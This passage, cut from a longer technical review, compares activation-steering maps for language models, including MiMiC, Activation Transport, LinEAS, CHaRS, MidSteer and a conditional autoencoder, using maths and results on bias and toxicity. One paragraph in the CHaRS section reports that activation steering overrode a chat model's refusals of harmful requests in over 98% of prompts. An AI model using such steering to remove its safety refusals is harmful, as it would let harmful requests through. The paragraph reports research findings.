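$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2 = \|\mu_X - \mu_Y\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_X) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_Y).$$

Before steering, this gives $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s)$ for two men and $\|\delta\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_s) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)$ for a man and a woman. After steering, the men's activations have mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, so both expressions equal $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)$ and their difference is zero. This holds even if the activations are not Gaussian.

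This guarantee is limited because it depends on the covariances only through their traces, the total variances. Mean matching also achieves it whenever the two groups have the same total variance. In the running example, both total variances are 5, so mean matching reduces the expected bias from 25 to 0, even though the two ellipses still differ in shape.

Singh and colleagues therefore also sampled 1,000 biographies, found up to 128 nearest neighbours for each by cosine similarity, and recorded how many were of people of the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours were. They regard this as chance level because 52% of the biographies are of men, but that is the chance level only for a man's biography. Averaged over all the biographies, it is 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50%, so a slight tendency to cluster by gender may remain.

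The local structure could carry more bias than either result suggests. An average over all pairs of texts barely reflects the closest pairs, which are few and contribute little to the average squared distance. In the one-dimensional case above, the average squared distance is 2 both between two men and between a man and a woman, so the expected bias is zero. But in a large enough sample, every activation's nearest neighbours share its gender. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias after matching. A count over 128 neighbours can also hide clustering among the nearest few.

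### Fitting the map in practice

The formula for $W$ contains the inverse of $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, which exists only if the source covariance has full rank. For activations of 4,096 numbers, full rank requires at least 4,097 source texts. Bias in Bios has enough texts, but a set of a few hundred contrasting prompts is too small.

A covariance estimate can have full rank and still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the sample has 8,192 texts, twice as many as there are numbers in an activation. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, the variances along the main axes of the estimated covariance will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The matrix $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ then stretches some directions by a factor of about 3.4 when it should leave them unchanged. A mean estimated from the same sample is far more reliable, which is the main practical argument for mean matching.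 Abdullaev and colleagues avoid estimating full covariances because they found them too noisy and too computationally demanding at this size.

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Singh and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, to shorten Llama 2's activations from 4,096 numbers to 768 before classifying them. This reduces the distinct covariance entries from 8.4 million to about 295,000. But PCA does not account for how much the two groups differ along each direction, so it may discard a low-variance direction that matters for gender. The shortened activations also cannot go straight back into the model, because its later layers take all 4,096 numbers as input.

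Zhao and colleagues solve the second problem by applying the map only within a subspace and leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. They considered subspaces of 8 to 128 dimensions. For one model, using more than 32 dimensions worsened results on all three measures. Little data can be enough in such a small subspace. With 50 pairs of descriptions, their method already outperformed one that removes the suspect directions altogether, although results varied more between runs than with larger samples.

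The other common remedy is to regularise the covariance. Singh's (2025) thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, reports that the source covariance lacked full rank in some settings with little data. Adding a small constant to its diagonal, 10⁻⁵ in the bias experiments and 10⁻⁷ in the toxicity experiments, made it invertible.

A constant this small makes the formula computable, but the map may still be unsafe. Suppose the sampled men do not vary at all along some direction, while the sampled women have a variance of 0.1 there. With 10⁻⁵ on the diagonal, $W$ stretches this direction by a factor of about 100. The stretching does not affect the sampled men, but a new text that deviates even slightly in that direction will end up far from anything the model normally produces. Such directions are common when both samples are smaller than the number of dimensions,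 because each sample varies in directions that the other does not.

Shrinkage gives more protection. Zhao and colleagues replaced each estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$, in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, with

$$(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{k}\,I + \epsilon I, \qquad \rho = 0.05,\quad \epsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

This moves every variance 5% of the way towards the average variance. If the average is 1 in both groups, the stretch in the example above falls from 100 to 1.7, but the steered activations no longer match the sampled target covariance exactly. Zhao and colleagues also capped the size of the correction at the 95th percentile of the corrections for the false descriptions they had used to fit the map.

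Applying the fitted map takes little compute. Multiplying an activation by $W$ takes about 17 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model already needs. Existing libraries can fit the map, and Singh and colleagues used one called Python Optimal Transport.

The activations used to fit the map still differ from those it is applied to. Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity map to the last token of complete sentences and then applied it at every step of generation, which they suspect limited its effect. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues fitted theirs to averages over whole biographies and applied it to single tokens. If averaging reduces both covariances by the same factor, $W$ stays the same. But single tokens lie further from the mean than averages do, and the part of the correction that comes from $W$ grows in proportion to that distance, so the map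 may change single tokens considerably more than the averages for which it is optimal.

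## Other maps that align two activation distributions

MiMiC takes a lot of computation to estimate because it depends on the covariance between every pair of numbers, or units, in an activation. Matching the spread of each unit and ignoring how the units vary together takes less computation. A team at Apple took this approach in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* and called it Activation Transport.

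### Activation Transport

For a single unit, the optimal transport map is simple even when the values are not Gaussian, because it preserves rank. A value larger than 30% of the men's values moves to the value larger than 30% of the women's. The exact map can be any rising curve, and storing a curve for every unit in a model would take a lot of memory, so Activation Transport replaces each curve with a straight line. The procedure for one unit is:

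1. Record the unit's average value over the tokens of each text, for $n$ source texts and $n$ target texts.
2. Sort both lists and pair them in order, smallest with smallest.
3. Fit the line $\omega a + \beta$ that predicts the target values from their source partners with the least squared error.

If $\tilde a^{(i)}$ and $\tilde b^{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values after subtracting their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, the solution is

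$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a^{(i)}\,\tilde b^{(i)}}{\sum_i (\tilde a^{(i)})^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a .$$

With source values of 2, 4 and 6 and target values of 5, 6 and 7, $\omega$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 4, so 2 moves to 5 and 6 moves to 7. The 2024 preprint misprints the denominator as the sum of squared target values. That formula would make $\omega$ 2 here and stretch the values instead of shrinking them.

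For an activation of 4,096 units, the map needs only 8,192 fitted numbers, compared with about 17 million for MiMiC. When the map applies to all values, it can be merged into the model's neighbouring weights, so it adds no computation during generation.

The drawback is that Activation Transport leaves the correlations between units unchanged. In the running example, the two units have a correlation of 0.75 for men and −0.75 for women, but each unit already has the same variance in both groups. If the clouds are Gaussian, the fitted slopes are therefore 1, and Activation Transport is the same as mean matching. For Gaussian clouds, it equals MiMiC only when the correlations between units are the same in both groups, as in the first of the three small examples in the previous section, where the units are uncorrelated in both groups.

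The line also does not always match the variance. In the earlier example, half the men's values are −1 and half are +1, while three quarters of the women's are 0 and the rest are −2 or +2. MiMiC leaves the men's values unchanged, but Activation Transport fits a slope of 0.5 and moves them to −0.5 and +0.5. The moved values are closer to the women's on average, but their variance is 0.25, while the women's is 1.

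The Apple team applied such maps at many layers, fitting each map to activations from the model with the earlier maps already in place. They moved all values when adding a concept, but only those within the range of the source texts when suppressing one, because a few hundred texts contain little information about extreme values.

A strength setting $\lambda$ blends the original value with the steered one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(\omega a + \beta)$, so 0 means no steering and 1 means the full map. In tests that steered Gemma 2 2B to write about concepts such as football, the concept appeared most often near $\lambda = 1$, in a median of 87% of sentences. With a version that only shifted the means, the peak was at about 2.5. Scaling the units as well as shifting them did not reduce toxicity further. Activation Transport, which does both, reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17%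 to 0.56%, and the mean shift alone reduced it to 0.54%.

### Training the maps of all layers together

Fitting layers in sequence lets each map adjust to earlier ones, but each is chosen only to match activations at its own layer, regardless of its effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), later published as *LinEAS*, trains all the maps together by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Each unit gets a scale and a shift, as in Activation Transport.

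The training loss compares the steered source texts with the unsteered target texts at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{n}\,\big\|\tilde U_{\ell j} - \tilde V_{\ell j}\big\|^2 + \gamma R .$$

Here $\tilde U_{\ell j}$ is the sorted list of values of unit $j$ at layer $\ell$ for the source texts, and $\tilde V_{\ell j}$ is the corresponding list for the target texts. The first term is therefore the squared one-dimensional transport distance, summed over all units and layers. The penalty $R$ grows as scales move away from 1 and shifts from 0. A larger $\gamma$ leaves more units unchanged.

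The loss still compares units one at a time, but in principle it can respond to correlations indirectly, because each layer mixes the previous layer's units. If two groups match unit by unit at one layer but their units correlate differently, the groups may no longer match unit by unit at the next layer, which the loss penalises.

Joint training helped most when there was little data. With 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, LinEAS reduced the share of Gemma 2 2B's continuations that were toxic from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Activation Transport reduced it to 1.60%. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for Activation Transport. In the same comparison on DeepSeek-7B, the two methods performed about equally.

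A later replication suggests that more data can close the gap for some models. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) fitted both methods to 2,000 comments per group. On Gemma 2 2B, the toxic share fell from 3.3% to 0.5% with Activation Transport and 0.6% with LinEAS. On Llama 3.2 3B, LinEAS still did better, reducing the toxic share from 3.6% to 1.2%, compared with 1.9% for Activation Transport.

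The penalty matters for side effects because it limits how much of the model the steering changes. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rodríguez and colleagues restricted the intervention to about 1% of the units without losing any of the reduction in toxicity. General performance improved slightly, but it gradually declined when they trained for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

Maps trained this way also interfered less with one another. The researchers trained separate maps for concepts such as "night" and "elephant" and applied them in pairs. Both concepts appeared in 19% of texts with the penalised version of LinEAS and 1.3% with Activation Transport. When the prompt simply asked for both concepts instead, they appeared together in 17% of texts.

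All the maps so far weight every example in a group equally, although some toxic comments express toxicity much more clearly than others. Dixon and colleagues gave more weight to the examples that most strongly affect the model's probability of producing text about the concept. They estimated this effect with influence functions. The weighting changes which values get paired when fitting the line.

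The weighted version of LinEAS reduced toxicity further in most comparisons with little degradation, but the weighted version of Activation Transport was much less reliable. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the share of texts containing a chosen everyday object from 71% to 72%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 47% to 27%, close to guessing. On Llama 3.2 3B, the object appeared less often than without steering. Concentrating on the clearest examples can evidently leave too few to fit a map that doesn't damage the model.

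### Several clusters in each group

A map that applies the same shift to all texts, or one linear function per unit, cannot treat different kinds of text differently. Abdullaev and colleagues designed Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS) for groups that consist of several clusters, such as the kinds of harmful request they found in chat models. They started from optimal transport between mixtures of Gaussians, which uses a separate version of the MiMiC map from each source cluster to each target cluster. To avoid estimating covariances, they assumed that paired clusters have the same covariance, which reduces each map to a shift.

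The method first sorts each group's activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm. Let the source clusters have centres $a_i$ and the target clusters centres $b_j$. A small optimal transport problem then determines how much of each source cluster to send to each target cluster. The cost is the squared distance between centres, with an extra term that smooths the assignment. The solution is a table of weights $P_{ij}$, and the map is

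$$T(x) = x + \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x, a_i)\,(b_j - a_i)}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x, a_i)} ,$$

where $k(x, a_i)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near the centre $a_i$ and falls towards 0 with distance. Each activation thus moves by a weighted average of the shifts between clusters, and the nearest source clusters count most. With one cluster per group, the formula is mean matching.

Replacing the mean difference with this shift raised the rate at which steering overrode Gemma 2 9B Instruct's refusals from 91.3% to 98.1%, a difference of 7 prompts out of 104. On six other chat models, the rate rose by 1 to 7 percentage points. Both versions of steering considerably reduced the Gemma model's scores on general benchmarks.

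For biographies, the clusters could make matters worse. Suppose the first number in an activation encodes gender and the second encodes occupation. 80% of men are surgeons, at (0, 0), and 20% are nurses, at (0, 10). 20% of women are surgeons, at (4, 0), and 80% are nurses, at (4, 10). Ideally, changing gender from male to female would shift every man's activation by (4, 0). Mean matching shifts each one by (4, 6), because the average occupation value is 2 for men and 8 for women.

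There are too few male nurses to fill the large cluster of female nurses, so the transport plan sends three quarters of the male surgeons there and only a quarter to the female surgeons. If we ignore the smoothing, the map shifts male nurses by the ideal (4, 0) but male surgeons by (4, 7.5), even further towards nursing than mean matching does. It also places the male surgeons between the two clusters of women, where no woman's biography lies.

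If both groups had the same mix of occupations, CHaRS would map each cluster to its counterpart, but in this example mean matching would then also give the ideal shift. Clusters help when the difference between the groups varies between kinds of text. Clustering alone does not require the method to keep occupation fixed.

### Switching concepts without labels

Mean matching and MiMiC apply only to the source group, so the user has to know which activations belong to it. Gaintseva and colleagues instead looked for a single affine map that can be applied to every activation. They extended LEACE, which makes the covariance between activations and the group label zero, and derived LEACE-Switch, which reverses its sign:

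$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) .$$

Among all affine maps that satisfy this condition, LEACE-Switch has the smallest mean squared change. For two groups and an invertible covariance, it is

$$f(x) = x - 2\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta ,$$

which is LEACE with its correction doubled. It reflects each group's mean about the overall mean, so the two means change places if the groups are equally large. In the running example, with as many men as women, the men's mean moves from (1, 1) to (4, 5) and the women's from (4, 5) to (1, 1), while the man at (3, 2) moves to about (4.2, 3.6). If activations have an overall mean of zero and identity covariance, the map simplifies to $h - 2(s^\top h)s$ for a mean difference $s$ of length 1. This is a reflection that practitioners already used.

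LEACE-Switch is the right solution only if every text in the data has either the concept or its opposite, and the user wants to swap the two completely. Gender labels in Bias in Bios meet the first condition because they are binary. The second condition fails for someone who only wants to turn men's biographies into women's, since the same map also turns women's biographies into men's.

MidSteer relaxes both assumptions. It uses separate indicators for the source concept, $Z_1$, and the target concept, $Z_2$, which need not cover all the data, and requires

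$$\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2) .$$

After the map, activations vary with the source concept in the way they previously varied with the target concept. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the covariances of the original activations with the two indicators. For one pair of concepts and an invertible covariance, the map with the smallest mean squared change is

$$f(x) = x + \frac{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} c_1}\,(c_2 - c_1) .$$

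The fraction is a linear score for how strongly an activation expresses the source concept. The map doesn't change an activation with a score of zero. The vector $c_1$ points from the overall mean to the mean of the texts with the source concept, and its length is the distance between those means times the share of texts with that concept. The vector $c_2$ is the same for the target concept. The map therefore moves the source mean onto the target mean if the two concepts are equally common in the data, and otherwise moves it too little or too far.

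In an experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, both maps turned requested horses into motorcycles about equally well, but they differed when the prompt asked for a motorcycle. LEACE-Switch made the images look much more like a horse, and their similarity score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7. The constraint does not guarantee this result, because it contains no condition on texts that already have the target concept. Such texts stay in place only if their average score for the source concept is near zero, which seems plausible for horses and motorcycles among many other subjects.

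It is not plausible for a binary gender label. If every biography is either a man's or a woman's, then $c_2 = -c_1$, and the MidSteer formula reduces to LEACE-Switch. Making the change one-way would require fitting the map on data that also includes texts about neither group, or applying it only to men's biographies.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, switching "toxicity" to "helpfulness" with MidSteer reduced a toxicity score on harmful prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch at the same setting. Gaintseva and colleagues used a strength of 5, but the optimal map in the theorem has a strength of 1, so the result supports the direction of the correction more than the claim that its size is optimal. They estimated the concept covariances from 1,000 samples and the overall covariance from 50,000, so the method still needs a large covariance matrix. Unlike MiMiC, MidSteer is not designed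 to match the shapes of the two groups.

### A nonlinear map with the concept as an input

The rank-preserving map at the start of this section suggests a more general approach. The map first replaces a man's value with its rank among men, then looks up the value with the same rank among women. The rank is a code that carries no information about gender, since ranks are spread evenly in both groups. The lookup recovers the value from the rank and the gender.

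Simai and colleagues trained neural networks to do this for whole activations. An encoder $e$ turns an activation $x$ into a code, and a decoder $d$ receives the code and the concept value $c$ and tries to reconstruct $x$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i)\big\|^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{ind}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(X), C) .$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence and can detect nonlinear relationships. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if the code and the concept are independent. Since the decoder already receives the concept, the code can drop it without making reconstruction worse. To steer, one encodes an activation $x$ and decodes the result with another concept value $c'$, which gives $d(e(x), c')$.

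An autoencoder whose codes are independent of gender addresses the main limit of mean matching and MiMiC, which leave any difference beyond the first two moments in place. If independence is perfect, men's and women's codes have the same distribution. If reconstruction is also perfect, decoding the men's codes as female reproduces the entire distribution of women's activations.

Applied to every token, full replacement is risky because small reconstruction errors accumulate as the model writes. Simai and colleagues therefore kept the original activation $h$ and added only the difference between two decodings:

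$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big] .$$

Errors that appear in both decodings cancel. If reconstruction is perfect and $\beta = 1$, $d(e(h), c)$ equals $h$ and the rule gives the same result as full replacement. If changing the concept input always changed the decoder's output by the same vector, the rule would add a fixed steering vector. A trained decoder can instead make the change depend on the rest of the text. When steering away from toxicity, the researchers set $c$ to "toxic" for every token, which avoided classifying tokens during generation. They obtained a somewhat better balance of toxicity and fluency than MiMiC at most settings.

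The encoder worked well as an erasure method on the biographies. A probe trained on its codes for BERT's activations identified gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while another identified occupation with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, occupation accuracy was about 61% with the supervised version of Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method.

Simai and colleagues model an activation as $x = f(u, c)$, where $c$ is the concept and $u$ is everything else, and make the strong assumption that $u$ and $c$ are statistically independent. Under this assumption, they prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of $c$, decoding with $c'$ gives exactly $f(u, c')$, so steering changes only the concept.

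In the biographies, occupation is part of $u$ and depends on gender, so the assumption fails. A code that preserved occupation in full would contain some information about gender, so a code independent of gender has to leave out some information about occupation. The decoder must then fill in what is missing partly from the gender input, and changing that input can therefore change the occupation. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and in their simulation small departures from it did little harm.

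The proof of exact steering also needs a second condition, that no rearrangement of the content $u$ leaves its distribution unchanged. In the rank example, an encoder could rank men from the bottom and women from the top. These codes would also be independent of gender and allow perfect reconstruction, but steering would turn the lowest man's value into the highest woman's. If the content has a finite number of possible values, the condition holds when they all have different probabilities. If the content varies continuously, such rearrangements always exist, so the proof does not guarantee exact steering. Optimal transport rules out the reversed ranking, which moves values further than necessary, but the autoencoder's loss does not penalize distance. In practice, the method presumably relies on neural networks tending to learn smooth maps that give similar codes to similar texts.

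The table compares these maps with the two closed-form maps from the previous sections. The data column shows how much data researchers used or, for MiMiC, the minimum needed for an invertible covariance.

| Map | Statistics matched | Form | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | Means | One fixed shift | Hundreds of texts per group |
| MiMiC | Means and covariances | Full matrix and shift | More source texts than units, or regularisation |
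| Activation Transport | Mean of each unit, spread approximately | Scale and shift per unit, fitted layer by layer | Hundreds of texts per group |
| LinEAS | Distribution of each unit, approximately | Scale and shift per unit, all layers trained together | 32 texts per group |
| CHaRS | Cluster centres, approximately | Shift that depends on the activation | About 400 to 500 prompts per group |
| LEACE-Switch | Covariance with the group label, reversed in sign | One affine map for all texts | 1,000 samples for the concepts, 50,000 for the covariance |
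| MidSteer | Covariance with the source label, set to that with the target label | One affine map for all texts | Same as LEACE-Switch |
| Conditional autoencoder | Whole distribution, if training succeeds perfectly | Nonlinear encoder and decoder | Enough labelled texts to train both networks |

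## What the steering achieves, and its cost in fluency and content

A fitted map turns one activation into another, but the user still has to choose which layer and tokens to apply it to, which activations to move and how far to move them. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a steering benchmark, notes that its results depend on the layer, the pairing of the training texts and the steering strength. Results from different papers are hard to compare when these choices differ.

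### Where in the model, and on which tokens

Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2's last hidden activation, from which the model computes the next word, at every step of generation. Simai and colleagues did the same with Qwen2.5-7B. Mean matching adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to this activation, which changes each word's score by a fixed amount, given by $E\delta$, where $E$ is the model's output matrix. MiMiC also adds a term that depends on the activation, so its changes to the scores vary with the context.

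A change this late affects later tokens only through the words the model picks. A change at a middle layer also enters the computations for later tokens, but Simai and colleagues avoided earlier layers because attention to unmodified tokens in subsequent layers partly undoes the change. Attention should undo less of the change if the map also modifies the prompt's tokens. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered every token of the prompt and the answer.

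Researchers have no agreed way to choose which layer to steer. Ong and colleagues found the range of layers where steering reliably worked and took one near its centre, such as layer 16 of 34. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and kept the one that did best on validation data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used layer 20 for two Gemma 2 models, which is three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one.

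Steering also depends on which tokens the maps are fitted to. Singh and colleagues fitted their toxicity maps to the last tokens of complete comments, but during generation the maps are mostly applied to mid-sentence activations, which may have a different mean and covariance. Simai and colleagues reduced this mismatch by fitting to the last token of prompts that break off mid-sentence, where generation starts. Some mismatch remains because every later step continues text that the steered model has written.

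### Which activations to move

Singh and colleagues' rule for toxicity, which moves only activations nearer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one, selects those with

$$\delta^\top\Big(h - \frac{\mu_s + \mu_t}{2}\Big) < 0 ,$$

so it is a linear classifier that requires no training beyond computing the two means. It makes errors when the groups overlap. In the running example, if the clouds are Gaussian, about 9% of the men's activations lie nearer to the women's mean. The rule leaves these in place, so mean matching moves the men's mean only 91% of the way. Simai and colleagues instead steered every activation during generation, which avoids such omissions but also changes text that needed no correction.

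### How far to move them

Simai and colleagues gave every map $g$ a strength setting like that of Activation Transport:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(g(h) - h\big).$$

The published maps have $\alpha = 1$. For mean matching, $\alpha$ only multiplies $\delta$. For MiMiC, it also changes how much the map stretches the cloud. In the running example, the full map's factors of 0.5 and 2 along the two diagonals become 0.75 and 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.375 and 2.25 at $\alpha = 1.25$. At $\alpha = 2$ the first factor is zero, so the map flattens the cloud onto a line and removes all differences along the first diagonal. The covariances in this example match only at $\alpha = 1$.

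### Fairness in occupation classifiers

Singh and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between the shares of men and women whose occupation a classifier gets right, known as the true-positive-rate gap. For an occupation $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(y) = P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{man}) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Y = y,\ \text{woman}).$$

If the classifier recognises 70% of male nurses and 90% of female nurses, the gap for nurses is −0.2. The overall figure is the root mean square over the $K = 28$ occupations:

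$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \mathrm{Gap}(y)^2}.$$

They steered the activations of men's biographies towards women's, then trained a logistic regression to predict occupation. The table gives the overall gap, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
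| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Mean matching | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| MiMiC | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

MiMiC reduced the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Matching the covariances accounted for nearly all of the improvement for Llama 2 and about three quarters for BERT, but only about a quarter for GPT-2.

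Some of the remaining gap is probably noise. The measure gives every occupation the same weight, but the dataset includes only 136 female rappers. If a quarter of them were in the test set and the classifier recognised 70% of those, the standard error of that share would be about 8 percentage points. Even an unbiased classifier would therefore show some gap.

A more serious limitation is that Singh and colleagues trained a new classifier after steering, so it could adapt to the changed activations. Simai and colleagues trained their classifiers once, on the original activations, and kept them fixed. They steered women's biographies towards men's, and MiMiC did worse than mean matching on all three models:

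| Model | Accuracy without steering | Mean matching | MiMiC | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | 0.109 (78.2%) | 0.154 (74.0%) | 0.105 (78.2%) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8% | 0.115 (84.2%) | 0.178 (78.1%) | 0.110 (83.7%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.4% | 0.100 (82.3%) | 0.141 (77.1%) | 0.097 (81.8%) |

All three methods changed the gender detected by a fixed probe in more than 99% of cases, so MiMiC's success at steering does not explain the difference. The two experiments also differ in the direction of steering and the type of classifier, since Simai and colleagues used a nonlinear network. Still, the fixed classifier is a plausible reason for the reversal. Mean matching preserves the distances between the women's activations, but MiMiC stretches them, which can push some occupations across the boundaries that the fixed classifier learned, whereas a new classifier can learn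 new boundaries.

For text generation, the test with a fixed classifier is more relevant, because the layers that process a steered activation keep their original weights.

### Dialect and sentiment

Singh and colleagues also varied how strongly the concept was correlated with the attribute to preserve. They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with sentiment labels based on emojis. Every sample had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and with each sentiment, but the share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% to 95%. They then trained a sentiment classifier on Llama 2's activations.

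Without steering, the gap between dialects rose from 0.064 to 0.193 as the correlation grew. When the researchers steered Standard American English towards African-American English, the gap stayed at or below 0.051 for shares up to 90%. At 95% it was 0.069 with mean matching and 0.086 with MiMiC. Singh and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that steering completely removed the dependence on the correlation.

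Accuracy fell sharply when the correlation was strong. It hardly changed at a share of 50%, but at 95% it fell from 90.7% to 64.7% with either map. These figures come from the paper's full table of results. The main text gives lower accuracies for the same experiment but shows a similar decline, and describes the effect on accuracy as moderate.

Some loss is expected, because a classifier could previously use dialect as a shortcut to sentiment. But 64.7% is also far below the 84.5% that the classifier reached when dialect carried no information about sentiment. The mean difference explains why. Suppose an activation is the sum of a dialect part and a sentiment part. Let $d$ be the vector from Standard to African-American English and $v$ the vector from negative to positive. If 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive and 5% in the other, then

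$$\delta = d + (0.95 - 0.05)\,v = d + 0.9\,v .$$

Steering the dialect by mean matching therefore also changes the sentiment, moving every Standard American English tweet 90% of the way from negative to positive. Most of these tweets are negative, so they end up almost exactly where the positive tweets in the other dialect are. The distance along $v$ between the average positive and the average negative tweet shrinks to 19% of its original size.

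### Less toxic text

Singh and colleagues tested text generation on 10,000 harmless prompts that GPT-2 large sometimes continues with toxic text. The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored them. On average, the most toxic of the 25 scored 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with mean matching and 0.29 with MiMiC.

They also report a toxicity probability, which they describe as the share of continuations scoring above 0.5, but the other results suggest that it is the share of prompts with at least one such continuation. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. In a further test, they compared moving only the activations nearer to the toxic mean with moving all of them, and measured the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which should need no correction.

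| Method | Activations moved | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | Nearer to the toxic mean | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean matching | All | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC | Nearer to the toxic mean | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| MiMiC | All | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

MiMiC reduced toxicity most, but when applied to all activations, it more than doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text. One reason may be that it stretches harmless activations that already have the target shape. In the running example, applying the map to the women's cloud raises its total variance from 5 to 16.25, while mean matching leaves it at 5.

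Better results were already available in 2024. DExperts, a method that relies on additional fine-tuned models, reached a toxicity probability of 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2, better than MiMiC on both measures. The affine maps have the advantage of needing neither fine-tuning nor gradient computations during generation.

A method can score well on toxicity just by steering harder. Simai and colleagues therefore varied the strength of each method and compared them at settings where the text stayed about equally close to the prompt's topic. They measured this "topicality" as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and its continuation. Qwen2.5-7B continued 1,000 prompts by 20 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token.

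| Method and strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Mean matching, 1.5 | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| Activation Addition, 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Conditional autoencoder, 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation Addition, 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| MiMiC, 0.9 | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Conditional autoencoder, 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
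| Activation Addition, 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Conditional autoencoder, 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At a topicality of about 0.30, where MiMiC is close to its published strength, it reduces toxicity by 79%, but the text is less fluent and strays further from the prompt. Activation Addition leaves more toxicity at the same topicality but has a lower perplexity, so matching covariances brings no clear overall gain. At about 0.35, the differences in toxicity between MiMiC, Activation Addition and the autoencoder are too small to rank them. Switching to a different type of GPU changed 232 of the unsteered model's 1,000 continuations, although all the settings in the table were run on a single GPU.

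The perplexities in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Simai and colleagues scored the text with the unsteered version of the model that wrote it, and always choosing the most likely token gives low perplexity. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, because it is easier to interpret as the strength changes. MiMiC raises cross-entropy for Qwen by 0.14 per token at strength 0.5, 0.43 at 0.9 and 0.80 at 1.25, so the increase grows faster than the strength. The 2024 results for GPT-2 correspond to an increase of 0.22.

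### Content that a fixed probe no longer finds

Topicality measures the finished text. Simai and colleagues also examined the activations, using a toxicity probe and a topic probe they trained on Qwen's unsteered activations. The topics were 20 clusters of prompts with similar embeddings. Without steering, the topic probe identified the correct topic for 52.0% of prompts.

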